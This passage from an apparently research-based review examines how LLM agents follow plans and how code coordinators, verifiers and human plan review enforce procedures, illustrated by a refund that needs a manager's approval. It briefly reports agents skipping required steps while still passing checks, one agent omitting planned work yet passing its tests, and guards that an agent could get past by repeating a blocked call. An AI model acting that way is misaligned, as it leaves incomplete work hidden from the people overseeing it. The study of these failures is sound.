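Agents rarely follow long plans in full, partly because each added step is another chance to deviate. An agent with an 80% chance of following each step would follow 33% of five-step plans in full and 11% of ten-step plans. The Mind2Web figures roughly fit this pattern, so they don't suggest that models are less likely to follow each step when a plan is longer. On ALFWorld, the figures for Qwen and Gemma fall more steeply as plans get longer. The limit of 24 actions per run may contribute, because an agent that runs out of actions can't complete its plan.

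The figures also differ a lot between benchmarks. Agents preserved more plans on WebArena than on the others, even when the plans were equally long, so the difference must have some cause other than plan length, such as the kind of task or the rules for matching steps to actions. Oota and colleagues attribute WebArena's better figures to short plans, averaging fewer than four steps, but their table gives an average of five to seven.

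These percentages are also uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan. Two people who judged the same 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71 of them. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. The matching program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34).

A plan in the prompt made little difference to success. Across the 12 combinations of benchmark and model, it raised the success rate in six and lowered it in six, and the largest gain was 4.4 points. By contrast, removing SWE-agent's plan hurt all four models in the other study. One likely reason is that SWE-agent's plan contains advice from experienced programmers, whereas a plan the model writes for itself adds no new information. Tan and colleagues similarly found that plans from an untrained planner often made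 agents worse on ALFWorld.

On ALFWorld, a model acting as judge rated DeepSeek's self-written advisory plans 2.84 out of 3 on average, but the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. Across planning modes, a plan's rating was at best weakly correlated with task success (*r* between −0.06 and 0.18).

### Matching the program to the plan

Success rose much more when a program enforced the structure. The table shows success rates in percent on three benchmarks. "Predefined" to "Search" are the results when the researchers imposed one mode on every task, and "Model's choice" is the result when the program enforced the mode that the model declared:

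| Benchmark and model | Plain loop | Plan in prompt | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44 | 48 | 56 | 63 | 84 | 92 | 72 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 54 | 54 | 55 | 66 | 71 | 80 | 67 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 11 | 15 | 52 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 56 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38 | 36 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 40 | 42 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 18 | 22 | 30 | 24 | 33 | 30 | 31 |
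| SWE-bench, Gemma | 13 | 13 | 25 | 17 | 29 | 21 | 26 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 46 | 47 | 37 | 39 | 54 | 58 | 46 |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33 | 34 | 36 | 32 | 40 | 58 | 40 |
| WebArena, Gemma | 32 | 30 | 29 | 36 | 38 | 31 | 43 |

On Mind2Web, success was at most 15% with any design.

Oota and colleagues emphasise that DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% with the advisory plan to 92% on ALFWorld, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The higher figures come from the best of the four modes, which they identified from the results. When the program enforced the mode that DeepSeek had declared, success rose to 72% on ALFWorld and 42% on SWE-bench. These smaller gains are a better estimate of the effect of enforcing the model's own choice.

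The budgets weren't fully equal either. Every design was limited to 24 actions per run, but search could execute up to four candidate plans, each from a fresh start, before a judge picked one. It used 3.35 candidates on average. To check how much this mattered, the researchers ran the plain loop three times and had the same judge choose among the results. On ALFWorld, the repeated loop reached 53% with DeepSeek and 66% with Qwen, well below search's 92% and 80%. Search also stayed ahead on WebArena, but the repeated loop did about as well on SWE-bench.

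The hierarchical mode did best on SWE-bench, but it generally used more tokens and model calls than the plain loop. Three runs of the plain loop with a judge scored 41% with DeepSeek and 30% with Qwen, close to the hierarchical mode's 44% and 33%. More computation could therefore explain much of the hierarchical mode's advantage, although higher token use did not always come with higher success.

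An agent can also leave most of its plan unfinished even when a mode is enforced. In one set of SWE-bench runs, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans averaged almost 14 steps, and the agent completed two of them. It completed the whole plan in only 0.5% of tasks, so the gain on SWE-bench can't have come from carrying out whole plans. The gain may have come from giving each worker a smaller task, which would fit the earlier evidence on shorter prompts, but the experiment didn't test that separately.

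The predefined mode, which holds the agent to a fixed list of steps, had mixed results. Gemma's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 15% with an advisory plan to 52% in the predefined mode. DeepSeek gained eight points on ALFWorld and one on SWE-bench, but lost ten on WebArena.

### Choosing a planning mode

The models were poor at choosing among the four modes. In 11 of the 12 combinations, enforcing the model's choice did worse than using the best single mode for every task. The exception was Gemma on WebArena, where enforcing the model's choice scored 43% and the best single mode scored 38%.

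The models Oota and colleagues tested showed no reliable ability to match the mode to the task. A model could have this ability and still favour a weak mode overall, so they shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, which keeps how often it picks each mode but breaks the link to the task. In all ten combinations they tested, the real choices did about as well as the shuffled ones, with differences between −2.5 and +0.9 points.

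Letting the model reason before choosing a mode didn't help consistently. It lowered DeepSeek's success rate on all four benchmarks, including a drop from 72% to 66% on ALFWorld. Showing the model example tasks paired with suitable modes was more useful. With reasoning turned on, examples raised DeepSeek's ALFWorld score from 66% to 81%, but gains on the other benchmarks were about five points or less.

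Choosing a mode for each task more accurately might not help much. With perfect choices among the four modes, DeepSeek could complete 55% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 44% using the hierarchical mode alone. But much of that gain may come from having four attempts at each task. When the researchers ran the hierarchical mode three times and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, DeepSeek solved 54%. A developer could probably do nearly as well as choosing for each task by testing the modes on a sample of tasks and then using the best one throughout.

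### When departing from a plan is sensible

An agent may depart from a plan because it has learned something the planner didn't know. One of Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld logs includes both a sensible departure and a bad one, and a compliance score doesn't distinguish between them. The agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can, and its plan allowed for the tomato being in the fridge or on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then took the tomato from the countertop, so it was right to abandon the fridge route. It spent the remaining 16 actions at the microwave, heating the tomato twice and opening and closing the door, and never went to the garbage can.

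Some of the evidence favours the agents' judgement over the plan. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first, which Liu and colleagues consider the better order. Across the four models, there were also 31 cases in which a model failed to solve an issue in all three runs with the standard plan but solved it without a plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept changing its patch without success. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. The researchers suspect that in some of these cases the model remembered the solution from its training data.

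Other departures from the plan were probably mistakes. V3 and R1 often ignored parts of the standard plan, but they did much worse without it, so they had no better procedure of their own.

The closest thing to a direct test is the comparison between the predefined and sequential modes. A program enforces both, but only the sequential mode lets the agent revise the remaining steps. The sequential mode did better in 7 of the 12 combinations and worse in 5. Revision raised all three models' scores on ALFWorld by 4 to 11 points, which makes sense because the agent has to discover where things are. On SWE-bench, it helped DeepSeek slightly but lowered Qwen's and Gemma's scores by 6 to 8 points. Whether revision helps seems to depend on both the task and the model.

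Neither study shows whether particular departures from the plan helped. Researchers could test this by restarting runs from the point where the agent left its plan, holding it to the plan in half of them, and comparing the results. But task success is the wrong measure for some rules, which should be followed even when breaking them wouldn't change the result. The shop wants a manager to approve the 620-dollar refund before the payment goes out, even if the customer is owed the money and the agent would have paid the right amount.

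## Letting program code choose the next step

The shop can make sure it gets the manager's approval by having code, rather than the model, set the order of the steps. In a coordinator-controlled workflow such as STAGE, code chooses the next step and the model does one bounded task at a time. Many deployed agents seem to work roughly this way. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of 20 case studies used workflows that developers had defined in advance.

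A coordinator matters most when the procedure counts as well as the result. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes CXBench, a customer-service benchmark that scores a run as a "false pass" if it reaches the right final state but skips a required disclosure or consent.

### One refund under a coordinator

Suppose the shop writes its procedure as a graph whose arrows carry conditions. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, print a step of this kind from a loan procedure. A tool returns a risk level, and the program moves to one step if the level is "acceptable" and to another if it is "high". The identity check for the coffee machine refund could work like this:

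1. The coordinator loads the step. It gives the model the instructions for checking identity, the customer's message, the account record and read-only access to the customer database. The payment tool is not available yet.
2. The model makes the judgment. The customer signed as Kate Miller, and the account belongs to a Katherine Miller at the same address. The model returns "confirmed" and lists the fields it compared.
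3. Code checks the result. The answer must be "confirmed", "not confirmed" or "unclear", and the listed fields must match the database. If the result fails, the model tries again, up to a limit.
4. Code adds the accepted answer to the shared state, a record of the case that later steps can read.
5. Code tests the conditions on the outgoing arrows. "Confirmed" leads to the order lookup, "unclear" to a question for the customer, and "not confirmed" to an employee.

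The rest of the run repeats this cycle:

| Step | Added to the shared state | Condition that holds | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Delivered 12 days ago; 620 dollars | The order exists | Apply the eligibility rule |
| Apply the eligibility rule | Eligible | Eligible, and the amount is above 500 dollars | Get approval |
| Get approval | Approved | The manager approved | Send the payment |
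| Send the payment | Payment reference | The payment went through | Write to the customer |

The coordinator guarantees that each move from one step to the next follows an arrow in the graph, and that the arrow's condition held in the shared state when the coordinator followed it. The 620-dollar payment can't start until the shared state contains an approval, whatever text the model produces. This assumes that the graph and the code are correct and that the model has no other way to reach the payment system, such as a general command line.

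In *COVENANT*, Wang, Zheng and Wei (2026) prove similar guarantees for a system that turns written instructions into a graph and runs it one step at a time. Every update to the controller's state has passed all the checks enabled for it, and a rejected result leaves that state unchanged. The proofs do not cover the outside world. If a tool acts before the check, rejecting the result doesn't undo the action, so the shop has to check a payment before sending it.

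The guarantee also doesn't cover whether a judgment inside a step is correct. If Kate were actually Katherine's sister, living at the same address, a "confirmed" from the model would still have the right format, and the coordinator would pay the wrong person while following only permitted steps. Balaji and colleagues found a simpler mistake of this type, in which an agent replaced a customer's credit score of 720 with 700, an example value in the tool's description.

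Such errors can remain even when the routing improves. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, tested ARTIC, which converts written procedures into workflows where code chooses the next step. Across 11 procedures, it raised average success from 46–62%, depending on the model, to 82–85%. But on a procedure for vetting businesses, success rose only from 44–48% to 62–64%. In that procedure, the agent has to use its experience to decide whether a mismatch between a company's name and its website is a typo or a sign of fabrication.

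### STAGE on five workflows

Luo and colleagues compared STAGE with a single agent that received the complete policy and chose its own steps. Both used the same model, evidence and success criteria. They were tested on five workflows. Referral Abuse came from SOP-Bench, while Retail and Telecom came from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer. The other two were the bank's own procedures for handling disputed card payments (Smart Dispute) and checking payslips for fraud (Paystub Fraud Detection). Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the graphs for review.

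Four inexpensive models attempted the public workflows and three of them attempted the bank's, which makes 18 pairs of model and workflow. The table gives Pass^3 in percent, first for the single agent and then for STAGE:

| Workflow | Steps in graph | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral Abuse | 6 | 88.0 / 95.5 | 79.0 / 88.5 | 73.0 / 89.0 | 84.5 / 94.5 |
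| Retail | 5 | 37.5 / 65.0 | 27.5 / 72.5 | 32.5 / 65.0 | 60.0 / 70.0 |
| Telecom | 13 | 32.5 / 92.5 | 25.0 / 72.5 | 27.5 / 57.5 | 27.5 / 80.0 |
| Smart Dispute | 26 | 54.0 / 96.0 | 24.0 / 90.0 | 24.0 / 70.0 | – |
| Paystub Fraud Detection | 25 | 21.6 / 68.6 | 17.6 / 82.4 | 27.5 / 62.7 | – |

STAGE did better in all 18 pairs, by 7.5 to 66 percentage points. The gains were smallest on Referral Abuse, a straight sequence of six steps that the single agent already handled well.

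Pass^1 also rose in every pair, but sometimes by much less than Pass^3. With Gemma on Retail, Pass^1 went from 78.3% to 80.8% while Pass^3 went from 60% to 70%, so STAGE mainly made the agent more consistent there. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Smart Dispute, Pass^1 and Pass^3 were both 96%, so 48 of the 50 cases succeeded in all three runs and the other two failed all three.

Smart Dispute also allows a comparison by procedure length, measured as the number of operations a case requires. An operation counts as completed only if it succeeded after all its direct prerequisites had succeeded. These are the ranges across the three models for the longest procedures:

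| Measure, long procedures | Single agent | STAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Required operations completed | 45.6–70.2% | 88.7–98.3% |
| Right outcome, no forbidden action, every required operation completed | 0% | 70.2–91.2% |

The single agent scored 0% because it never completed all the required operations. In 72–77% of its runs on these cases, it still reached the right outcome without attempting a forbidden action, and those runs count as successes in Pass^1 and Pass^3. A bank that looked only at outcomes would miss the incomplete operations. STAGE did worse on long procedures than on short ones with all three models, so enforcement reduced the effect of length without removing it.

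STAGE usually cost more to run than the single agent. It cost 5 to 14 times as much with Haiku, though never more than 38 cents per case, and 0.8 to 1.3 times as much with Gemma. Each step has to produce structured findings and evidence, and every rejected result requires another call to the model.

### Why STAGE helped

Luo and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. In the first, every step received the whole policy, but code still chose the route. In the second, each step kept its own portion of the policy, but the model could pick any step in the graph as the next one. The table shows Pass^3 in percent:

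| Workflow and model | Single agent | Whole policy at every step | Model chooses the route | Full STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5 | 70.0 | 45.0 | 92.5 |
| Telecom, Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 72.5 |
| Smart Dispute, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.0 | 64.0 | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| Smart Dispute, Haiku 4.5 | 24.0 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 90.0 |

Giving every step the whole policy lowered performance by 22.5 to 74 points, and letting the model choose the next step lowered it by 12 to 56. These results are the clearest evidence available on why enforced workflows help. Code routing and step-specific policies also depend on each other. For Haiku, removing either one eliminated most or all of STAGE's advantage, so code routing helped little when the model still had to find the relevant rule in a long policy at each step.

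The graph came from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the cheap ones that ran the workflows. Opus worked out which passages of the policy matter at each step and which step comes next. Both ablations remove some of that work, so they show that dividing the policy well and choosing a good route help, but not that the cheap models could have done either.

The routing ablation was also severe, because the model could jump to steps that the graph doesn't allow next. A milder option is to let the model choose, but only among actions whose prerequisites are complete. Wang and colleagues tried this on 85 tasks, using Claude Code with the model GLM-5.1:

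| Arrangement | Success |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 40.0% |
| Model chooses among actions whose prerequisites are complete | 42.4% |
| Controller follows the graph | 70.6% |
| Controller follows the graph and checks each result | 74.1% |

Almost all the gain came when the controller took over choosing the next step. Wang and colleagues caution that the arrangements they compared came from two versions of their software, and that the added checks slightly lowered success on their full set of 120 tasks. Still, the result agrees with STAGE's second ablation and comes from a different team using public benchmarks.

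STAGE's results have several limits. The researchers work at BMO, the bank piloting the system, and outsiders can't repeat the tests on the bank's two private workflows. However, the gains on the public Telecom tasks were nearly as large, at 30 to 60 points. Luo and colleagues chose models for their low price, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. They also did not count the work of writing, validating and maintaining the graphs. ARTIC typically converted a procedure in under five minutes, at an average cost of less than three dollars, but those figures don't include an expert's time.

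### JourneyBench

In STAGE's tests, the tools generally worked and the case files were available. JourneyBench, a benchmark by Balaji and colleagues, also tests what happens when a tool fails or the customer can't supply something. It contains 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications, in which GPT-4o plays the customer and the tools return prepared responses.

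The benchmark compares two agents. The static-prompt agent receives the entire procedure as one prompt, with the branches written as if-then statements and all the tools available. The dynamic-prompt agent receives one step at a time. After each tool call, a program reads the response, picks the next step and replaces the prompt and the tools.

Balaji and colleagues score adherence to the procedure with the User Journey Coverage Score. If the agent's sequence of tool calls differs in any way from the expected one, the conversation scores 0. Otherwise its score is the share of tool parameters that the agent filled in correctly:

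score = (correct parameters) / (expected parameters)

The final figure is the average over all conversations. This strict measure can penalize a harmless extra call more than a wrong payment. For example, if a refund requires four tool calls with eight parameters in total, an agent that looks up the order twice scores 0, while one that makes the right calls but refunds the wrong amount scores 7/8.

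The table gives the static-prompt agent's score first and the dynamic-prompt agent's second:

| Model | Everything works | A tool fails | Information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.51 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.33 / 0.82 | 0.26 / 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.23 / 0.50 | 0.29 / 0.78 | 0.24 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.24 / 0.31 | 0.26 / 0.35 | 0.26 / 0.33 |

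With the two GPT models, the graph made no difference when everything worked. It helped when a call failed or a required input was missing, because the static-prompt agent often carried on, while the dynamic-prompt agent, which used the graph, stopped. Averaged over the three domains, the graph raised GPT-4o's score from 0.56 to 0.72. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.65 with the graph, higher than the larger GPT-4o without it.

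These scores partly reflect what the graph enforces. An agent that has only the current step's tools can't call a later step's tool too early, so it is bound to do well on a measure of tool order. JourneyBench left out ReAct agents because they are too slow for live calls, and the models it tested are now old. Balaji and colleagues work at Observe.AI, which uses the dynamic design to handle over 6,000 customer calls a day.

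### Guiding an agent from outside

A policy graph can also steer an agent that keeps its own loop. In *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a second model, the verifier, runs before the agent answers each customer message. It starts from the last recorded position in the graph and moves forward until it reaches a step that the conversation and tool results don't yet satisfy. PolicyGuide then adds that step to the agent's context as guidance. For the coffee machine, the guidance might be to get the manager's approval before sending any payment.

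Code stores the position in the graph and blocks the agent's first attempt at an unauthorized change, such as an early payment. But after one block, the code lets further attempts through until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignored the guidance and immediately repeated the call would succeed.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on τ²-bench, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. They compared it with a plain ReAct agent and with PolicyGuard, their earlier system, which checks only the calls that change something. The table shows Pass^4, the percentage of tasks that succeeded in all four runs:

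| Domain | Tasks | ReAct | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Retail | 114 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Telecom | 114 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 61.4 |

The large gain came in Telecom, where the order of steps matters most. In the paper's analysis, 54% of Telecom's policy requirements concern order, compared with about 4% in Retail and 5% in Airline. Telecom agents often have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do on their phone, and verify the result. A guard that runs only when the agent tries to change an account checks few of these steps. On Retail, PolicyGuide's lead was not statistically significant.

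Two variants tested what the graph and the verifier each contribute. One put the graph in the agent's own prompt and removed the verifier. The other kept the verifier but gave it the written policy instead of the graph. These are again Pass^4 percentages, with smaller sets of 40 tasks for Retail and Telecom:

| Domain | ReAct | Graph in prompt | Verifier with written policy | Verifier with graph |
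|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 62.0 |
| Retail | 57.5 | 35.0 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Telecom | 25.0 | 32.5 | 35.0 | 67.5 |

Putting the graph in the prompt helped little and clearly hurt performance on Retail, which fits the earlier evidence on advisory plans. The verifier performed much better with a graph than with prose, probably because it could record the exact status of each request.

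Kang and colleagues also checked whether the Telecom agents followed the required order. PolicyGuide reached the right result by a valid procedure in 56% of 160 runs, compared with 18% for ReAct and 13% for PolicyGuard. But more than a third of PolicyGuide's successful runs broke at least one ordering rule. The guidance cost about 40 cents per conversation.

A theorem in the same paper shows why advice at intervals can't guarantee compliance. With a perfect verifier whose rejections are binding, the agent is certain to stay within the procedure if and only if the verifier runs before every action that could be the first departure from it. PolicyGuide runs mainly when the customer writes, so an agent that takes several actions between messages can depart from the procedure unchecked. Its verifier is a language model, so it can also misjudge a step.

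### When the graph is wrong

The coordinator enforces a mistake in the graph as strictly as a correct rule. If someone at the shop types 5,000 instead of 500 as the approval threshold, the coordinator will pay every refund between those amounts without asking the manager. An agent working from the correct written policy might skip the approval for some of those refunds, but not for all of them.

COVENANT raised overall success from 43% to 73%, but success on the airline tasks fell by four points. In one airline task, the customer wanted to cancel every reservation that had a single passenger. The graph had no step for going back to the next reservation, and the agent often cancelled one and stopped. In 24 of 25 combinations of agent and model, COVENANT failed this task and the agent alone succeeded. The proofs did not rule this out because they require only that a graph contain no forbidden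 path, and a graph can meet that condition even if it omits a necessary step.

ARTIC may have had a similar problem with its warehouse inspection procedure. Qwen3-235B succeeded on 80% of cases when it read the original text and on 50% with the compiled workflow. The other two models also scored 50% with the workflow, which suggests that the workflow limited the result. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to steps that need judgment.

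One reply is that people can review a graph before anyone uses it. In JourneyBench, a language model drafted ten procedure graphs, and five contact-centre employees checked each for logic, coherence and suitable complexity. Only four graphs passed every check with all five reviewers. Consistent errors are also easier to find than occasional ones. A single 620-dollar test refund would reveal the wrong threshold, and one edit would fix it for all later cases.

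Software can also find some errors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks for building agents and classed 783 of them as defects in a workflow's logic. About a quarter of these defects were visible in the graph's shape, such as a loop with no exit. One runaway loop between agents produced a 47,000-dollar bill. The other defects depended on how steps behave, as when two parallel steps overwrite each other's results. Their program, APSIS, examines a workflow without running it. It found 84% of the bugs in a test set, 91% of its warnings were correct, and it found 36 new bugs in real workflows. But finding a mistake like the 5,000-dollar threshold requires comparing the workflow with the policy, because the threshold itself is well formed.

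ARTIC attempts such a comparison with dry runs, in which a model invents test cases and simulates both the written procedure and the compiled workflow on each one. In one medical workflow, the compiled version checked that a referral existed but not whether it came from a qualified source. The two simulations gave different results for a referral from an unqualified person, which exposed the missing check. ARTIC's success was 16 points lower without its checks on the translation.

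### When a request has no path

A correct workflow graph can still be incomplete, because it can express only the task structures its designers anticipated (*SemaClaw*, 2026). *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sorts unexpected requests into three types. To give one of each, a customer requesting a refund might ask for an exchange instead, try to confirm the payment before proving their identity, or answer a question with a complaint about the courier. The graph would need many more arrows to handle each possibility at every step.

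FlowAgent lets the model choose its actions, but code rejects any whose prerequisites are missing. The model can answer an unrelated question at any time, but it can't tell a patient that an appointment is booked before calling the booking tool. On Shi and colleagues' own dataset, FlowAgent's success rate with GPT-4o fell from 68% in ordinary conversations to 32% in those with unexpected requests. They call the decline slight, which seems an understatement. A ReAct agent with the procedure in its prompt fell further, from 63% to 18%, so freedom alone didn't solve the problem either. The researchers did not test an agent routed entirely by code, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a fixed graph would have done.

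The simplest remedy is to give every decision an extra option for when none of the others fits. In the alarm workflow that García-Carrasco and colleagues describe, a model picks which of the user's alarms a request refers to, and one option is "none of them". Picking that option leads to a step that explains the problem to the user and ends the run.

A coordinator can also hand the case to a person. *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of ways to handle failures in agent workflows, lists this as the general fallback. Frequent handovers are already normal. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that 68% of deployed agents run fewer than ten steps before a person has to intervene. But agents can misjudge when to escalate. In an audit of 18 failed PolicyGuide runs, ten failed because the verifier transferred the customer too early, and eight failed because the agent didn't transfer the customer when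 it should have.

The third option is to let the model reason freely again. In *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), a system for scientific work, a workflow that can't continue ends with a recorded reason and returns control to the main agent. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a router that looks for another path when a tool fails and calls a model only if none exists. For instance, if every payment provider is down, the model has to suggest the best alternative to a refund.

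When the model reasons freely and picks its own actions, the guarantee about transitions no longer applies, so the original risk returns. The shop could limit the damage by making the payment tool available only within the workflow. Outside it, the model could still answer questions, propose an exchange or send the customer back to an earlier step, but it couldn't pay anyone.

*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues against hard blocking for most actions, because customers change their goals and evidence can arrive in several valid orders. Its program shows the model only the current part of a procedure and records departures from it without preventing them. Compared with showing the whole procedure, this helped two strong models across seven domains but hurt weak ones. On banking tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 75% to 49%.

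The same model improved in JourneyBench, where it also saw one step at a time. One difference is that JourneyBench's program moves to the next step by itself, whereas in Yu and colleagues' system the model has to report when a part is finished. GPT-4o-mini often kept making checks after it had done what the customer wanted, which accounts for some of its failures. Even Yu and colleagues recommend hard guards for irreversible actions, which for the shop would include sending the payment.

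## How people direct an agent through its plan

Code can make an agent follow a graph, but people still decide what the graph contains and when to overrule it. They can edit a plan before it runs, approve or stop a step, or change a rule for all later runs. The shop's manager could correct the plan for the coffee machine refund, refuse the 620-dollar payment when the agent requests it, or lower the approval threshold from 500 to 300 dollars for every customer.

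A high success rate doesn't show that any of these controls works. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had coding agents carry out 32 plans that developers had reviewed, and also ran the same tasks 16 times with no plan. All 48 runs passed every test, so the success rate showed no benefit from the reviews. But the tests didn't cover the user interface, and one agent passed them despite omitting the web and mobile changes in its plan and finishing only the server side. To find out whether the developers had steered the agents, Felder and colleagues had to trace each of the developers' requests into the code.

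### Editing a plan before it runs

The 16 developers each planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager. For one feature they used the plan mode built into Claude Code or Codex, where the developer requests changes in a chat. For the other they used Waypoint, an editor extension that lists a plan's assumptions, decisions and completion criteria separately, so the developer can comment on or reject each one.

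| Measure | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

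With Waypoint, the developers made more requests about substance, and the agents carried out nearly all of those that entered the final plan. Checks during the work, rather than the plan format, could account for much of the difference in how reliably agents carried out requests. Waypoint also instructs the agent to record evidence for each criterion as it works, and six of the seven requests that agents missed in the built-in mode concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small increments.

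Developers rated their control higher with Waypoint (4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.25) and were more willing to let the agent proceed alone. However, they did no better on a short quiz testing their understanding of the code and the plan.

Editing can also make a plan worse. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo and six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of the initial plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the run. Some could control the execution, where they approved each action, gave feedback or specified a different action. Others could do both or neither. The researchers scored plan quality from 1 to 5, and the last four columns give the percentage of correct results:

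| Task | Original plan | After editing | Neither | Editing only | Step control only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |

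Editing clearly helped only with the currency task. The plan for that task put two transactions into one step, but the program turned each main step into a single action, so it dropped one. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but few did, even though the tutorial had explained the rule. On all three tasks with a correct plan, editing lowered the plan's quality, and on the alarm task it also significantly lowered success. Deleting was the most common edit made with the buttons, so participants may have removed details that the agent needed.

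Average success across the six tasks was 54% with no user involvement and 56% with both kinds of user involvement, which is not a significant difference. Involvement also made the work more demanding and left participants less confident. The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. A current model would probably write fewer flawed plans, so editors would have less to fix but just as many chances to make a good plan worse.

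People may want to edit a plan even if it would succeed, because they have preferences the agent doesn't know about. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files, shows its plan as a list of steps in plain language and waits for the user to accept it. In a study of 12 people reported in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), most edits before the run reflected such preferences. Four participants said the system followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it hadn't taken up their changes.

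Mozannar and colleagues also report that help from a simulated user raised Magentic-UI's success rate from 30% to 52% on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. The simulated user was a language model with access to a person's written solution plan for each question. It also supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where Magentic-UI produced none. The experiment shows that an agent can use good advice, but not whether ordinary users would give it.

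### Changing one part of a graph

A graph should make it easier to change one part of a plan and leave the rest alone. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 people at an industrial research lab, who corrected plans drawn as dependency graphs. With the basic tools, they could edit steps and arrows by hand or ask a model to rewrite the whole plan. The advanced tools also let them merge and split steps or have the model rewrite only a selected part. Participants' plans were slightly better with the basic tools, even though they expected the advanced tools to be safer and some compared a full rewrite to rolling dice.

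A second experiment helps to explain this. The researchers took correct plans, damaged each in one place, and gave a model an instruction for undoing the damage. They then ran the repaired plans for 50 maths problems, which produced these percentages of correct answers:

| Repair needed | Rewrite the whole plan | Rewrite the selected part | Generate a list of graph edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86 | 13 | 27 |
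| Correct a step's description | 86 | 90 | 91 |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76 | 2 | 17 |

Local rewriting worked well for changes within one step but badly for changes to the graph's shape. In the basic version, the model received only the selected part, so it couldn't adjust the surrounding steps. Giving it the whole plan raised success at adding a step to 38%, still far below a full rewrite. Full rewrites left at least 97% of the steps outside the damaged part unchanged on average, so the danger participants saw in them was small here. For the shop, this suggests editing the text of the eligibility step locally, but regenerating and rechecking the whole graph when adding a fraud check.

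### Trust in plans that look right

The currency plan from the 2025 study gives the clearest evidence of undue trust. Among participants who couldn't edit it, 80–89% trusted it to produce the right outcome, although it never did. Even after the run, 52–56% trusted the result. Some written comments show why. One participant thought the plans looked nice and saw no room for improvement.

The study's overall measure of trust is harder to interpret. It counts trust as misplaced whenever a plan scores below 5, but the flawed credit card plan produced the right result in 72–78% of unedited runs. It also counts trust in the trip plan as justified because the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request when carrying it out. Across all tasks, about a third of the runs with a top-scoring plan ended in the wrong result, and a person who reviews only the plan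 can't catch these errors.

Some errors in a plan are also invisible to its reader. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners before building Waypoint. One described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow, a restriction recorded only in another team's wiki. Nothing in the plan showed that the agent hadn't read the wiki. Waypoint therefore makes the agent list the sources it couldn't reach and mark which assumptions have evidence behind them.

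People also check less as a session goes on. In the graph-editing study, participants grew to trust the model-assisted tools more, and tired participants began to accept plausible results they would have checked earlier. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who accepted a wrong answer often gave the agent's reasonable-looking process as their reason.

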